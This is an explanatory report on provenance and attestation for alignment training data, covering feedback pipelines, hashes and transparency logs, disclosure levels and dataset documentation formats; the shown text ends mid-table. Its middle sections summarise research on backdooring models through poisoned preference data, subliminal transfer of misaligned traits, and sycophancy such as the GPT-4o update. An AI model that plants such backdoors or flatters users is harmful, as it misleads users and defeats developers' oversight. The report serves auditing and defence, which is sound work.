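# Provenance and attestation standards for alignment training data

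## What alignment training data are and what it means to trace them

Alignment training data are the data that developers use to shape a language model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. They include example answers that people write, judgements about which of two answers is better, ratings, and judgements that a second model makes in place of a person. They affect what the model refuses, how readily it agrees with its users and how long its answers are.

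A regulator, customer or researcher may want to know where alignment training data came from, what the developer did to them, and whether the developer actually trained the model on them. Provenance and attestation standards are rules for keeping and signing records so that an outsider can check the answers. Most candidate standards come from neighbouring fields, such as software security and digital media, where engineers faced similar questions earlier.

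### How feedback changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model's weights afterwards.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at OpenAI that other developers later followed in outline. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations, or ideal answers for the model to imitate, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts from this stage. The contractors also ranked machine-written answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to steer training on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The work of these few dozen people evidently had a large effect,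 since the contractors who judged the results preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

People and models can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can produce a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book, gives this as a core reason why training on rankings works. Each preference comparison records one such judgement as a prompt, two answers, and a mark for the answer the annotator chose.

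Developers usually turn comparisons into a score by training a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

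Here exp(a) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, for A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the push on the gap between the two scores is 2.7 times as strong for B. A mistaken label can therefore affect the reward model more than a correct one, because the model assigned the mistaken choice a lower probability.

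In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model (Lambert, *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book). Some developers leave out the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation for six model families, found this method in later versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

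### Judgements that do not come from annotators

AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a model. The developer gives that model written principles and asks it which of two answers fits them better. The stored result can look identical to a human comparison, so an investigator cannot tell from the file alone who or what made the choices. To trace an AI judgement, the investigator needs the name and version of the judging model, the instructions it received and the principles in force at the time. Chalkidis reports that the makers of Llama and Qwen acknowledge that models now generate most of their post-training data.

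A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, often with points attached. A rubric for a question about a feverish baby might give three points for advising a call to a doctor and one for plain language. A person or a model applies the rubric, and the total becomes the reward. Reducing the three points to one can change the score of the same answer. Some tasks don't need a person or a model to judge the answer. If a prompt asks for text entirely in lower case, a few lines of code can check whether an answer complies.

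User votes come from people using the product, who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers shown side by side. The voters have no training or written guidelines, and the developer may know little about them, but their votes can still matter a good deal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). In a passage of that account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

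### One judgement on its way to the weights

The feedback pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting a judgement to using it in training. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a reward model on 200,000 comparisons. A vendor supplies 120,000 of them, from 400 annotators who judge 300 pairs each. A model produces another 50,000 as AI feedback. The remaining 30,000 are votes by users who saw two answers side by side.

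*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the parts of an open collection of nearly 800,000 comparisons that combines paid human judgements, Reddit votes and judgements by GPT-4. One GPT-4 dataset makes up 43% of the total.

Before one of the vendor's annotators, number 217, sees two answers to compare, the developer has already chosen which prompts to include. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, removed near-duplicate prompts, allowed no more than 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information. The finished dataset holds only the remaining prompts, so an outsider cannot tell from it what was removed. A model then writes the two answers. Developers prefer to use the model they are training or a closely related one, so the annotator's judgement is about the output of one particular version.

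An annotator reads two model answers and marks which one they prefer. Some interfaces allow ties, but Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale that ruled them out. Some also let the annotator rewrite an answer, an option Chalkidis found in the published methods for early Claude models and for Llama 3. A rewritten answer is partly a person's work, so a record that names only the model as its source is wrong.

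The vendor may then reject the judgement. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with quality problems wasting more of the early batches. Removing unreliable annotators can change what a model learns from the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from feedback data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An outsider who receives only the cleaned file could not detect this change.

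Developers convert the judgements they keep into a training format. Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and treated all the others as equal, so eight possible marks became a choice between two answers. OpenAI had its contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, less any ties. The number of comparisons in a dataset can therefore be many times the number of rankings people made.

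The next step is weighting, and a file of comparisons is an incomplete account of the training data unless it includes the weights. Anthropic, for example, collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusted the balance between them afterwards. If the invented developer counts every user vote four times, the votes rise from 15% of the total weight to 41%, level with the vendor's annotators, even though none of the 200,000 records has changed.

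Training then uses the comparison to change the reward model slightly, usually in a single pass through the data. The reward model's scores are then used to update the language model's weights. Annotator 217's choice therefore affects the language model only indirectly, mixed with 199,999 others. Nothing in the final weights is labelled with the annotator's number, so connecting the two requires records kept at each step.

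### Provenance, documentation, attestation and disclosure

These four words concern different questions, and an outsider can draw different conclusions from each, but writers on AI transparency often use them interchangeably.

| Term | In the invented pipeline | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: the recorded origin of a piece of data and the history of changes to it | The annotator's number, the time, the model that wrote the answers, and every later edit, filter and weight | How a comparison reached the training set, provided that the outsider can see the records and the people keeping them were honest |
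| Documentation: a description of a dataset for people or machines, usually unsigned | A data sheet about the 400 annotators and their instructions | How the developer describes the dataset, but nothing firm about any particular file |
| Attestation: a signed statement that a named party makes about a specific artifact or step | The vendor's signed statement that one exact file holds 120,000 comparisons by 400 people | That the vendor made this claim about this file and cannot credibly deny it later |
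| Disclosure: information that a developer gives to the public or a regulator | A public notice that the training data included annotators' judgements, AI feedback and user votes | That the developer committed itself to this account, which others can compare with further evidence |

One document can fall under several headings. A data sheet that the developer publishes is both documentation and disclosure. If the developer also signs it, together with a fingerprint of the dataset, it becomes an attestation. A company can also have some of the four without the others. It may keep detailed provenance records but disclose none of them, so only its own engineers can trace a fault. Another company may disclose a great deal but rely on memory and old emails instead of provenance records.

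Of the four, only attestation ties a named party to an exact file. It depends on a few cryptographic tools.

### Hashes, signatures, Merkle trees and transparency logs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 letters and digits, and changing one of the 200,000 labels produces a completely different hash. Anyone who has the original hash can recompute the hash from the file and compare the two to see whether the file has changed. The hash alone does not show who made the file or when.

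A digital signature identifies the vendor that delivered a file. The vendor keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs the hash of its delivery with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and the file. The check's reliability depends on the strength of the signature scheme and on how well the vendor protects the private key, since anyone who steals that key can sign as the vendor.

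A Merkle tree lets someone check that one record belongs to a dataset without seeing the rest. The developer hashes each comparison, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. The developer can publish the root and keep the comparisons private. To show that annotator 217's comparison belongs to the set, the developer provides that comparison and the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root. For 200,000 records, the path needs at most 18 hashes, which take up well under a kilobyte.

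A transparency log is a record that people can add to but cannot alter without detection. Its operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Anyone who saved an earlier root can ask for proof that the new tree contains everything the old one did. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates. A log of dataset roots would make it hard for a developer to swap datasets after a scandal and claim the new one was the original, as long as somebody outside the company keeps the log's earlier roots and checks them against later ones.

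These tools can show that a record has not changed since someone hashed it, and whose key signed it, but not that the record is true. If annotator 217 clicks on the left-hand answer 300 times without reading, the vendor can hash, sign and log the results, and every check will pass. The checks will also pass for deliberately poisoned comparisons and for the ordinary errors that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, such as a preference for longer answers. A fingerprint that the developer takes after filtering protects the filtered file but does not show what the developer removed.

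### How much is public in 2026

Very little tracing is possible without access to records, and developers publish few of them. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models. Some of the secrecy is contractual, since vendors' default terms often forbid customers from releasing the data they buy.

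Older material has also disappeared. OpenAI published the instructions it gave to its annotators in 2022 and later deleted them. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, reports having recovered the copy now in circulation. Chalkidis found that the makers of the six model families disclosed most in 2022 and 2023 and much less in later releases, and that they described filtering and the choice of prompts poorly throughout. Only Anthropic had published preference data from the projects in the survey, about 160,000 comparisons from its early work. Secrecy is one explanation, but Chalkidis gives more weight to others, including a shift of attention towards reasoning skills and the replacement of human judgements by AI feedback.

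*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly series, scored 13 companies on transparency, including what they disclose about training data in general. On average, the companies met 31% of the criteria on how they acquire data and 15% of those on the data's size, make-up and availability. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, but part of that fall may come from changes to the criteria, since 55 of the 100 were new and several others were stricter.

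Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which is part of the same index and covers the model o3, lists as "Not disclosed" the sources of new human data, the instructions given to the people who produced it, their pay and location, the use of customers' data and the sources of synthetic data. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter The Batch, lists the training data and methods of a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as undisclosed, apart from a broad description of public, proprietary and machine-generated material.

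Privacy will keep some records closed even when a company is willing to share them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) asks developers to release each annotator's judgements so that others can study disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an open dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries, which its creators aimed to make untraceable to any individual. An auditor who wants to check that a particular annotator exists needs identifying information that this kind of public release is designed to withhold.

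Commercial pressure explains less of the difference in disclosure between companies than one might expect. IBM met all of the index's criteria on data, computing power and the other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices account for much of this difference. But companies earn points for what they state, and scorers can award full marks without inspecting any training files.

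## What can go wrong with feedback data and which records would reveal it

An auditor with access to a developer's training files still needs to know what to look for. Hashes and signatures reveal later changes to a file, but many faults arise in the judgement itself or in the developer's choice of which judgements to keep.

### Deliberate poisoning

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, which makes the model do what the attacker intended when a prompt contains a secret phrase and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary tests probably won't reveal the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the phrase.

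*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), an early study of this risk, assumed that the attacker was one of the annotators. Rando and Tramèr altered part of Anthropic's public harmlessness data to label the harmful answer as the better one whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the phrase was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even when they altered 10%. Backdooring the language model itself was harder and required altering about 5% of the comparisons, because the attacker's labels affect it only through the reward model.

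The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the secret phrase, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

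This result is mainly about pretraining and carries over only partly to alignment data. When Souly and colleagues trained existing models on demonstrations, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They did not test preference comparisons, or whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Some evidence suggests that later training weakens such effects. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison that makes a model favour one name over another. Instruction training left about 40% of that effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion, all very small by current standards. For preference data, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026)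 cites a proof that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them.

In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, 5% was about 2,100 comparisons. In the invented dataset of 200,000 comparisons, 5% would be 10,000, or the whole output of 33 annotators. If the number of comparisons matters rather than the share, 2,100 would be enough, and seven annotators could supply them. Neither study shows which figure applies.

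Poison can also enter at more than one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they poisoned 2% of the demonstrations that teach a model to refuse, the backdoor worked on over 90% of prompts containing the trigger phrase. Clean preference training afterwards pushed the rate close to zero and seemed to remove the backdoor. But when they poisoned only 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and no more than 1% of the later comparisons, the rate came close to 100%. Where a separate reward model steered the training, poisoned demonstrations and poisoned comparisons each had little effect alone but succeeded together. An auditor who clears each supplier's data separately could therefore underestimate the risk, and needs a record that links the data from every stage to the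 same finished model.

If an annotator is the attacker, the provenance record will still be accurate, because the annotator did see those two answers and choose the harmful one. A random sample could easily miss a few hundred such comparisons among 200,000. The record becomes useful once investigators know the secret phrase in the attacker's prompts, because they can search for it, identify the accounts that submitted it and remove those accounts' other work before retraining. The record should also have separate entries for who wrote the prompt and who judged the answers. In Anthropic's data one person did both, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that splitting the two jobs would make the attack harder.

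### Traits that pass from one model to another

Model-written data can influence a model in ways a reader of the data would not expect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed one model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything other than numbers, then trained a second model, built on the same base model, on the rest. The second model often acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour this way.

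Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model's weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and largely disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion. They trained models on 25,800 lists of numbers from a model with a preference for cats. The model trained on all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while the one with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. But full training also passed on the preference when they used far more data, and penalties that keep a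 model close to its starting point made the transfer stronger. The same file can therefore be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, so an auditor needs the training settings as well as the data.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in the real training data of OLMo 3, an open model. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, objected to each answer with phrases such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12% before preference training and 32% after.

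The comparisons looked neutral. Of roughly 260,000, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model giving up a correct answer under pressure. Blank and colleagues traced most of the rise to the models that had written the answers. In nearly half of the comparisons, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on these comparisons alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better.

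In one experiment, models were trained on answers from 15 pairs of writers, with one writer in each pair supplying the preferred answers and the other the rejected ones. About 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in was accounted for by ln(C/R), where C is the rate at which the writer of the preferred answers gives in and R is the rate for the writer of the rejected answers. Preference training teaches a model the differences between the two writers, including unintended ones.

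Filtering out up to 60,000 of the comparisons that seemed most responsible made little difference, since 75,000 comparisons chosen at random were enough to produce the full effect. The fault was spread across so many comparisons that an auditor reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. A record of which model wrote each answer would have pointed to the cause. The data for Tülu 3, another open model, lack that record, so Blank and colleagues could not calculate how sycophantic the models that wrote the answers were. Their evidence covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

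A trait can also enter through selection, without anyone writing or altering an answer. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started from 740,000 comparisons in the open Tülu 2.5 collection and used a model to pick the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to be sycophantic. Models trained on this selection became more sycophantic than models trained on a random 25,000. This held for four models unrelated to the one that made the selection, and a second selection passed on misalignment. But Blank and colleagues got almost no effect when they used the technique on the OLMo 3 comparisons described above.

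Selection is hard to audit because every comparison in the smaller set is genuine, and a Merkle proof would correctly show that each one belongs to the published collection. The only fault is in which 25,000 comparisons the developer kept, so only a record of the selection step could expose it.

Some tests can find hidden traits in the data itself, and they work better with good records. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied sets of ordinary answers from which filters had removed every explicit mention of a bias. They compared the overall wording of each set with clean answers to the same prompts. Their method identified the subject of the bias with a score of 0.83 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) when they could use a clean version of the model that wrote the data, and 0.46 when they could not. Hu and colleagues instead searched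 for the instruction that would best explain a dataset. On lists of numbers, they recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Both groups tested datasets that researchers had built to carry a trait, which are easier to diagnose than a mixed commercial dataset.

Tests have so far failed to detect some other traits. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained small models on the outputs of a sycophantic model while excluding words of agreement and correction from the training signal. The new models still picked up about 63% of the original's sycophancy, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families. Madl concludes that the available safeguard against this sort of behaviour is control over the source model and the training pipeline.

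The developer should record which model wrote each answer, and that model's standing instructions, as carefully as it would for a judging model. An auditor can't tell from the name alone whether the model was sycophantic. Someone has to test it, so the developer must keep a working copy after the model is retired.

### Annotators who submit AI-written work

An annotator can paste two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice as their own. In an early study of similar behaviour, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the small sample of workers had used a language model. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*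 (2025), 34% of participants from an online research platform reported using language models to help answer open-ended questions.

Both figures concern written text, so neither is an estimate for annotators who compare answers. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so these annotators may have less reason to use a chatbot, and they leave no text for a classifier to examine. Demonstrations and rewritten answers are closer to the tasks in these two studies.

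If annotators use chatbots, the developer's account of its data becomes wrong. In the invented pipeline, the developer discloses that 50,000 of the 200,000 comparisons, or 25%, are AI feedback. Suppose that a third of the vendor's 400 annotators let a chatbot make all their choices. About 40,000 more comparisons would then be AI feedback, raising the true share to 45%. The vendor's signed statement that 400 people made its 120,000 comparisons would still pass every cryptographic check. An auditor also wouldn't know which chatbot the annotators used, so couldn't test it for sycophancy or other flaws.

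Timing and keystroke records can raise suspicion, for instance when an annotator judges two long answers in four seconds, but they can't establish how the annotator reached the judgment. An annotator who copies a chatbot's verdict from a phone may leave the same records as one who thought for the same length of time.

Human and machine work can also become mixed without anyone being dishonest. *The Feedback Provenance Gap*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co without measurements of its own, describes how a model gives a plausible but wrong answer, a user rates it highly, and the developer uses the rating to train the next model. If the developer doesn't record that a model wrote the answer, people may later mistake it for human work.

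### Honest votes that reward the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy after an update to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account a few days later, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. It reported that each had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and nothing in this account suggests fake votes or corrupted files. Neither account gives the weight of the votes in training, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the change the votes caused.

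OpenAI's review before release did not stop the update. The release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the other tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things. The same sort of signal had helped to train the model, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

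Sincere votes can still teach a model something harmful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) documents a real user who praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. Votes can also be insincere. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could lastingly change how a model that learns from feedback behaves for everyone. They used this method to plant invented facts, insecure programming habits and false financial news. The user in their scenario breaks none of the system's rules, so each vote would look legitimate in the records. A list of votes by account might show an unusual pattern, but only to someone already looking for one.

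The most useful record here is a dated list of the reward signals and their weights. If it shows that users' votes counted heavily, an auditor could ask the developer to train a version without them and compare the two models. Release records are also useful, including the doubts of testers whom the company overruled. An auditor couldn't determine from these records how much users' approval ought to count, because that depends on what the developer wants the model to be.

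### Changed instructions, disagreement and vendor error

Ordinary mistakes and changes of plan attract less research than attacks, but good records do more to expose them. Suppose the vendor's instructions favour complete answers for the first 60,000 comparisons and brief answers for the other 60,000. Annotators choose the longer answer 90% of the time under the first version and 10% of the time under the second. In the combined file the longer answer wins half the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives long and short answers the same score. A reward model trained only on the first batch would score long answers about 2.2 points higher than short ones (ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2), and one trained only on the second would score them about 2.2 points lower.

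If a feedback file doesn't record which version of the instructions applied to each judgement, a change in the instructions about length can look the same as real disagreement among annotators. The developer might discard a batch made under outdated instructions but would want to keep real disagreement.

Annotators' standards can also shift without any change in the written instructions. The tianpan.co post points out that annotators who work for months may come to judge the same answer more harshly, and that they can keep agreeing with one another while their shared standard shifts. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of stable judgement. Showing annotators some old pairs again would help detect the shift, if the developer has kept their original judgements.

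Other problems come from cleaning the data. Annotation errors and a shortage of experts both add noise, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, and removing some of it is reasonable. But cleaning can change what a model learns from the data, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they dropped inconsistent annotators. To reconstruct what a particular model learned from, an auditor needs the original judgements and the exact version of the filtering rules the developer applied, since those rules tend to change over time. Ideally, each processing step would also have a signature.

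Vendors also make errors. A fault in an export script could swap the columns for chosen and rejected answers. Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels shows how much this can matter, although there the swap happened to remove a fault. Swapping the columns in safety comparisons would train the model to prefer harmful answers. If the vendor hashes and signs the file after the export, the signature will be valid despite the error. To detect the swap, the auditor would need a record made when the annotator clicked.

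### Failures and the records that would expose them

The table begins with failures that a good record can expose and ends with those that leave a perfect record intact.

| Failure | Question for the auditor | Record that would help | Could a record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters comparisons after delivery | Is this the file that the vendor delivered? | The vendor's signed hash of the file | Yes. The altered file no longer matches the hash. |
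| The vendor swaps labels by mistake | Do the labels match what the annotators chose? | A record of each choice from the moment of the click | Yes, if the record predates the error. |
| Instructions change partway through | Which instructions did the annotator follow? | The version and date of the instructions beside each judgement | Yes for written changes. A gradual shift in standards can leave the record intact. |
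| Cleaning removes real disagreement | What did the annotators choose before the developer cleaned the data? | All original judgements and the exact filtering rules | Yes. |
| The developer selects comparisons that together carry a trait | How did the developer choose these comparisons? | The full collection, with the code and settings for the selection | Yes, if the record covers selection. Checks on single comparisons all pass. |
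| Attackers poison several training stages | Which datasets shaped this model, and who supplied them? | One list of datasets and suppliers for all stages | In part. It shows where the stages connect but not which examples are malicious. |
| A model passes on a trait through the answers it writes | Which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers? | The version and instructions of each model, and a working copy | In part. The record can be perfect, and the auditor must still test the models. |
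| An annotator poisons comparisons | Who wrote the prompt, and who judged the answers? | An account number for each task | Not by itself. A perfect record stays intact, but it helps to trace the damage later. |
| An annotator submits a chatbot's work | Did a person make this judgement? | Timing and keystrokes | No record can settle it. A perfect record of the clicks stays intact. |
| User votes reward flattery or serve a hidden purpose | How much did votes count, and did anyone test for sycophancy? | The weight of each reward signal, votes by account and the release tests | Only the influence of the votes. A perfect record stays intact, whatever the voters' motives. |

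## Documenting a feedback dataset

Some of the records an auditor needs, such as the annotators' instructions or the name of the model that wrote the answers, describe a whole dataset and usually belong in its documentation. A team can choose from at least nine published formats for this documentation. Most are for datasets of any kind, so a team can complete one in full and still leave out facts that matter for preference data.

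### What the documentation should cover

For preference data, it is especially useful to record the annotators' instructions, their pay, their demographics, how often they disagreed, which model wrote the answers, and the rule for merging several judgements into one label.

Pay affects how carefully people work. If the invented vendor pays one dollar per comparison and expects each to take four minutes, a careful annotator who takes the full four minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who clicks after 30 seconds earns $120. Annotators' demographics help a reader judge whose preferences the model is learning.

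Even the full annotation instructions may not tell a reader what the annotators rewarded. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that many annotation protocols leave the criteria for a good answer vague, particularly when the annotators are experts. The developers expect a reward model to learn the criteria from the judgements.

The merging rule can change what a reward model learns even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose that 60% of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B. If one annotator judges each pair, A wins 60% of the time over many similar pairs, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Now suppose that three annotators judge each pair independently and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. A then wins with probability:

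0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

A's lead becomes ln(0.648/0.352), or about 0.61 points. The reward model learns a preference about 50% stronger than the annotators' own, and users of the dataset can't detect this from a file of majority verdicts.

Developers lose information in a similar way when they turn ratings into comparisons. Lambert explains that for UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of GPT-4 ratings, and the datasets derived from it, developers usually pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The resulting record doesn't show whether the two answers were rated 5 and 4 or 5 and 1.

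### Questionnaires for dataset creators

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a list of questions that creators answer in prose. The questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance, including how much the data collectors were paid and whether the creators kept the raw data. The questions reprinted in HackerNoon's *Understanding Dataset Instances and Relationships* include one on errors and sources of noise. A team could describe disagreement among annotators there, but might not think to if it regards disagreement as normal.

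Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, focused on whose language a dataset contains. Their format has a section on the annotators' demographics, including age, gender, native language and relevant training, and another on why the texts were chosen.

CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is the closest fit for preference data because it is about paid annotation. Its questions cover the exact instructions and how the team chose the wording, the annotators' pay and demographics, patterns of disagreement, and the merging rule, which is how individual annotators' answers relate to the final labels. The format's main gap is information about the model that wrote the responses being judged. In 2022 most annotation tasks still involved photographs or text by people, so there was seldom a model to document.

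### Formats that software can read

Prose documentation is hard to search or compare across thousands of datasets. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and columns so that software can find and load them. Its responsible-AI extension adds fields for the annotation process, the number of human labels per item, the annotators' demographics and any software used for labelling. Another field covers annotator disagreement and how raw annotations are converted into final labels. Other tools have begun to build on the extension, including FAIRSCAPE, whose *Datasheet Property Reference* uses it for the responsible-AI part of its datasheets.

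The Data Provenance Standards are mainly about a company's right to use data. They began at the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, and IBM and 18 other firms helped write them. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* (Bobbit) lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. None of the eight is about annotators. A team could record that a model generated the data under data type, which includes the method of generation.

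IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial of the standards for several uses, including fine-tuning and alignment. IBM reported faster internal reviews of new datasets but gave no figures, and it acknowledged that other improvements made at the same time had contributed. The trial gives little indication of whether the standards would help an outsider examine feedback data.

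In March 2025 OASIS, an open standards organisation, announced a committee to turn the Alliance's work into a formal standard (OASIS, 2025). OASIS reported that the committee approved a draft for public review in May 2026 with six votes, one more than it needed. The review of Committee Specification Draft 01 ran until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). The standard is therefore still a draft, but the Alliance's earlier version is available to use.

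SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, which began as lists of the components in a piece of software. SPDX 3.0 has a dataset profile with fields for size, collection process, preprocessing, noise, known bias and intended use. It can also record that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. CycloneDX can list a dataset as a component, with a description, a sensitivity classification and the names of the people responsible for it. Both formats can include a hash of the dataset, but neither has a field specifically for annotators, so a bill of materials for a dataset of human judgements can look much like one for a dataset of physical measurements.

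Two further formats aim to combine the others. The AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification* extends the dataset card, the description page that accompanies a dataset on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. The specification requires a description of the people or systems that created the source data, which covers the model that wrote the answers. The sections on annotators, their guidelines and their agreement are optional. Making these sections optional is reasonable for a collection of photographs, but the annotators' choices are the main content of preference data.

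Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, set out a draft standard for the US standards agency NIST. They recommend describing the annotation guidelines and how the team measured agreement between annotators. For synthetic data, they recommend naming the software that generated it and stating how much of the dataset is synthetic. A signed list of hashes is optional, as is a description of who handled the data at each stage. The fields on composition and collection do not cover annotators' pay or demographics, although Amironesei also worked on CrowdWorkSheets. The "Payments" field is for the price of using the dataset.

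Following the draft is voluntary. NIST accepted comments on it until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be the last before the text goes to standards bodies.

In the table, "Yes" means the format has a question or field on the subject. "General" means the information would fit in a broader field, but a team could complete that field without including it.

| Format | Instructions | Pay | Demographics | Disagreement | Model that wrote the answers | Merging rule |
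|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
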